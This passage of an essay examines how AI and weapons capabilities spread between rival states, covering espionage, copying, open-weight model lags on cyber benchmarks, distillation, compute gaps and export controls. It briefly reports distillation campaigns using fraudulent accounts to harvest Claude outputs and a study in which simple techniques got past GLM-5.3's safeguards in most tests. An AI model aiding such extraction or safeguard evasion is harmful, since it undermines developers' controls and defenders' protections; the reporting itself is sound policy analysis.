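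This argument for secrecy works only if the leader would use its lead to be careful. In Gan's model of competing companies, by contrast, complete openness removes the reward for racing. Bostrom's case for openness is strongest for safety techniques and goals, where he considered it plausibly good in both the short and the long term. Sharing a safety technique can make even a rival's project less dangerous to everyone, though some techniques also make a model more capable and so more useful to the rival.

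A state could in principle keep its capabilities secret but publish its safety methods. The United States did something like this with nuclear weapons. In December 1962 John McNaughton, a Pentagon official, spoke publicly about American devices that prevent unauthorised use of a weapon, partly to encourage the Soviet Union to adopt similar ones.

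## Who ends up with the capability

Governments rarely share a capability with a rival on purpose, though McNaughton did so with nuclear safety devices. More often, rivals get it despite efforts to keep it from them. How long a lead lasts depends on how many ways rivals have to get the information and what else they need to use it.

### How capabilities reach rivals

Spying sped up the first Soviet bomb, but Soviet engineers still had to build the reactors and plants. Spies continue to target newer weapons. In 2016 Su Bin, a Chinese businessman, pleaded guilty in an American court to helping hackers steal data on military aircraft. Vetting and computer security make theft harder.

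Experts have skills that documents don't record. Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, lost his security clearance in 1950 because officials suspected him of being a communist. The United States kept him in the country for five years and then let him go to China, where he led the missile programme. Suspicion can drive experts away, even though a state can use travel rules to keep them at home.

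Secrecy cannot stop a rival from making the same discovery independently. This takes longest when the experiments need scarce equipment, and less time once the rival knows it can be done.

A rival can also copy a product. Soviet engineers took apart an American B-29 bomber that had landed in the Soviet Far East in 1944, and flew their own version in 1947. Sometimes the rival can buy what it needs. Britain agreed in 1946 to sell Rolls-Royce jet engines to the Soviet Union, where factories copied them for the MiG-15 fighter. Export controls can slow such purchases if all the main sellers take part, though smugglers and middlemen weaken the controls.

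It can be hard to tell whether a rival copied a capability or developed it independently. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, four months after OpenAI's similar o1. OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the output of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek later told reviewers at *Nature* that R1 had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples.

### Weapons that are hard to copy

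The political scientists Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) that advanced weapons are much harder to copy than they were a century ago. One of their cases is the British battleship Dreadnought, which made older battleships obsolete when it entered service in 1906. Germany had a ship of the same type in service by 1909, because its steelworks and shipyards already had most of the necessary skills.

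China took longer to match American stealth fighters, despite foreign suppliers and extensive espionage. The American F-22 entered service in 2005, and China's J-20 followed in 2017, at first with Russian engines. Gilli and Gilli attribute the delay to the complexity of modern fighters, which have a vast number of interacting parts, so a small fault can ruin the whole design. When Lockheed tested an early stealth aircraft, three screws that stuck out slightly made it easy to see on radar. Engineers learn to avoid such faults over years of trial and error, and much of what they learn never appears in a blueprint.

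The two cases differ in the rival's economic strength as well as in complexity. Germany was one of the world's leading industrial economies in 1906, whereas China was still much poorer than the United States when it began work on the J-20. A rival may also counter a weapon without copying it. Ukraine has almost no navy, but it has sunk several Russian warships with missiles and small drone boats.

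AI models are also complex, but a thief can simply run a copy. Even without theft, competitors have caught up with new models within months.

### How far open-weight models lag

Open-weight models show how quickly AI capabilities become available to everyone. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) finds when a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score on an index that combines many tests. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. A closed model had reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

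These lags grow by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model. Kimi's lag was only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. The real lead may be longer, because companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

The lag in hacking ability looks longer. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a cybersecurity index compiled by the research group Epoch AI. In October the highest-scoring open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Its score of 160 fell between those of two closed OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). Mantell and Stewart (2026) warn in *The Epoch Brief* that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

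Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) got a similar result in its own tests. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model, matched closed models four months older on 70 short hacking tasks. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. The institute had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026), it judged that the newer gap of 4 to 7 months had "broadly held".

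The result also depends on whether the test questions are public. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison on 17 sets of tests, found that open models lagged by 8 to 10 months on private questions but only 4 to 6 months on public ones. Developers can prepare their models for public questions, so public tests may make open models look better than they are.

Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 is a rough test of whether restricting access lengthens a lead. By late September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that similarly capable models had arrived. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, and GLM-5.3 still scored five points below Mythos Preview on Epoch's index. But a delay of five months or a little more is about what AISI found for closed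 models that anyone could buy, so restricting access apparently did little to hold back competitors.

Restricting access to Mythos Preview did give defenders time. The organisations with access found more than 10,000 flaws in important software before comparable open models appeared. Defenders no longer have that head start against models as capable as GLM-5.3. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of their simulated tests.

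### Training on a rival's answers

Chinese developers may owe some of their speed to distillation, which means training one model on the output of a stronger one. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Outsiders cannot check these figures without Anthropic's records.

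Anthropic accepts that distillation is a common and legitimate way for companies to make smaller versions of their own models. It objected that the three companies had broken its terms of service and its ban on users in certain regions. Critics replied that AI companies, including Anthropic, had trained their models on other people's writing without permission.

The practice seems to extend well beyond three companies. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found that Chinese organisations were using the output of American models in increasingly sophisticated ways, partly to make up for limits on chips (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026).

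Neither the number of exchanges nor the number of documents shows how much Chinese models gained. Blocking the accounts could lengthen American companies' lead if distillation explains most of the Chinese models' progress, but it would achieve little if Chinese developers rely mainly on their own research. Parekh (2026), in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, reports that in November American officials and AI companies acted against distillation, chip smuggling and the rental of chips in data centres outside China. The size of the Chinese models' lag in 2027 should show whether these measures made a difference, though it will be hard to separate their effects.

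### The gap in computing power

The American lead in computing power is much larger than the lead in models. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, use a database of chip imports to estimate that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China.

Individual sites show a similar difference. Huawei, China's biggest designer of AI chips, has one of the country's largest AI data centres at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images of the cooling equipment to estimate how much power the buildings could use, and Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside. They estimate that the site has as much computing power as about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90 per cent chance that the true figure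 lies between 36,000 and 141,000. The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much.

A comparison of sites leaves out the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report that cites the South China Morning Post, puts this at the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in 2026, or roughly 12 data centres like Horinger. It forecasts 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

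Chip-making fits Gilli and Gilli's argument well, because it depends on specialised machines and long experience. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce about a twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia, because it makes fewer and less powerful chips. Huawei is also short of the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of this memory as Chinese factories supplied in 2028, its output would be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

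Buying chips would close the gap much faster. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank that opposes looser export controls, calculates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China computing power that its own factories could not match until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

Chinese models are only months behind even though China has so few chips. Rented chips, distillation and more efficient methods probably help. A developer can also match a rival's test scores by training one good model, but it needs many more chips to run that model for millions of users. A chip shortage may therefore limit how widely a country can use AI more than how good its best model is.

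### Why spread may matter more than being first

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding argues that countries have risen economically by spreading a general-purpose technology through many industries, which takes decades. He thinks this matters more than dominating an important new industry, which is the common explanation for a country's rise.

Ding tests the two views on past industrial revolutions, including the one that began in the late nineteenth century. Germany led in chemistry and made most of the world's synthetic dyes, yet the United States became the most productive economy. Ding credits the spread of machine tools that made interchangeable parts. American manufacturers used these tools to make guns, then sewing machines, bicycles and cars. American colleges trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers, and professional societies agreed on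 standard sizes for parts such as screws. German industry was slower to adopt these methods, even though German scientists were often better.

The United States also had a huge domestic market and plentiful raw materials, so engineering education was not its only advantage. But if Ding is right, a government that monopolised AI research could keep the best model and still lose the economic contest. His argument matters less for a weapon that gives its owner an advantage within months. The atomic bomb, for example, changed the balance of power without having to spread through American industry.

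Ding has argued elsewhere that China is worse at spreading new technologies than at inventing them. Bego (2026) takes a different view in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, a paper for the London think tank Chatham House. Bego describes AI as three parallel races: to develop the best models, to spread AI through the economy and to find uses for it. Bego says China and smaller countries are better placed in the second and third races than in the first.

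### Countries outside the rivalry

When a great power restricts a technology, other countries can accept that they depend on that power or try to build their own. Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own atomic bomb. Its scientists had worked on the Manhattan Project, but the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 had ended American cooperation with them. The United States resumed close cooperation in 1958, after Britain had shown that it could also make a hydrogen bomb.

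Bego expects more countries to seek independence in AI. Governments increasingly see reliance on foreign suppliers as dangerous, and high defence spending gives them money to support companies at home. The European Union, Israel, South Korea, Britain and Ukraine already have growing industries in dual-use AI. If investors tire of paying for frontier models, cheaper open models could let more countries compete. But the result might be rival blocs whose systems do not work together. Bego calls these conclusions "inevitably speculative" and leaves AGI out of the analysis.

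The supply of chips is a strong reason for doubt. By Bogaart and colleagues' figures, countries outside the United States and China have together received about 18 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022. China is not yet much of an alternative supplier. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei has put off worldwide sales of its AI chips.

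Smaller countries can still gain some independence. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) describes how a public consortium in Switzerland trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and code. No foreign government can switch that model off, although it is not a frontier model. Downloaded Chinese and American models can't be switched off from abroad either, whereas Britain's AISI lost access to Mythos when the United States imposed export controls. Countries that rely on downloads still need somebody else to release the next model, and they usually need American chips to run it.

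Restrictions seem to push many countries to try to build their own AI, but few can succeed as Britain did with the atomic bomb. Britain had scientists who had already helped to build one, and it could make its own plutonium.

### What control has done to the lead

Limits on physical inputs have done the most to lengthen a lead over rivals. Somala and Bye think export controls are a main reason Huawei is unlikely to catch up with Nvidia by 2030. American firms led in chips before the controls of October 2022, so part of the gap would exist anyway. The effect on AI models is much less certain, because Chinese developers have stayed within months of the leaders. Scarce uranium and the need for large plants held back the Soviet nuclear weapons programme, but only for four years.

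Secrecy has a mixed record. It probably slowed German reactor research, but GCHQ gained no lasting advantage from hiding public-key encryption. Secrecy seems to work best when a rival would need expensive experiments to find the answer, and when the owner uses the discovery in the meantime.

Ownership and purchasing rules have mainly changed who holds a technology within a country. Soviet engineers would have needed the same uranium and reactors even if companies, rather than the government, had owned the American plants. The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic affected which American companies could supply the armed forces but did not slow Chinese developers.

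A single government AI project would concentrate power within the country, but it might also extend the country's lead over others. Denying customers access to the project's models would make them much harder to distil, but it would also prevent the wide use that Ding considers decisive.
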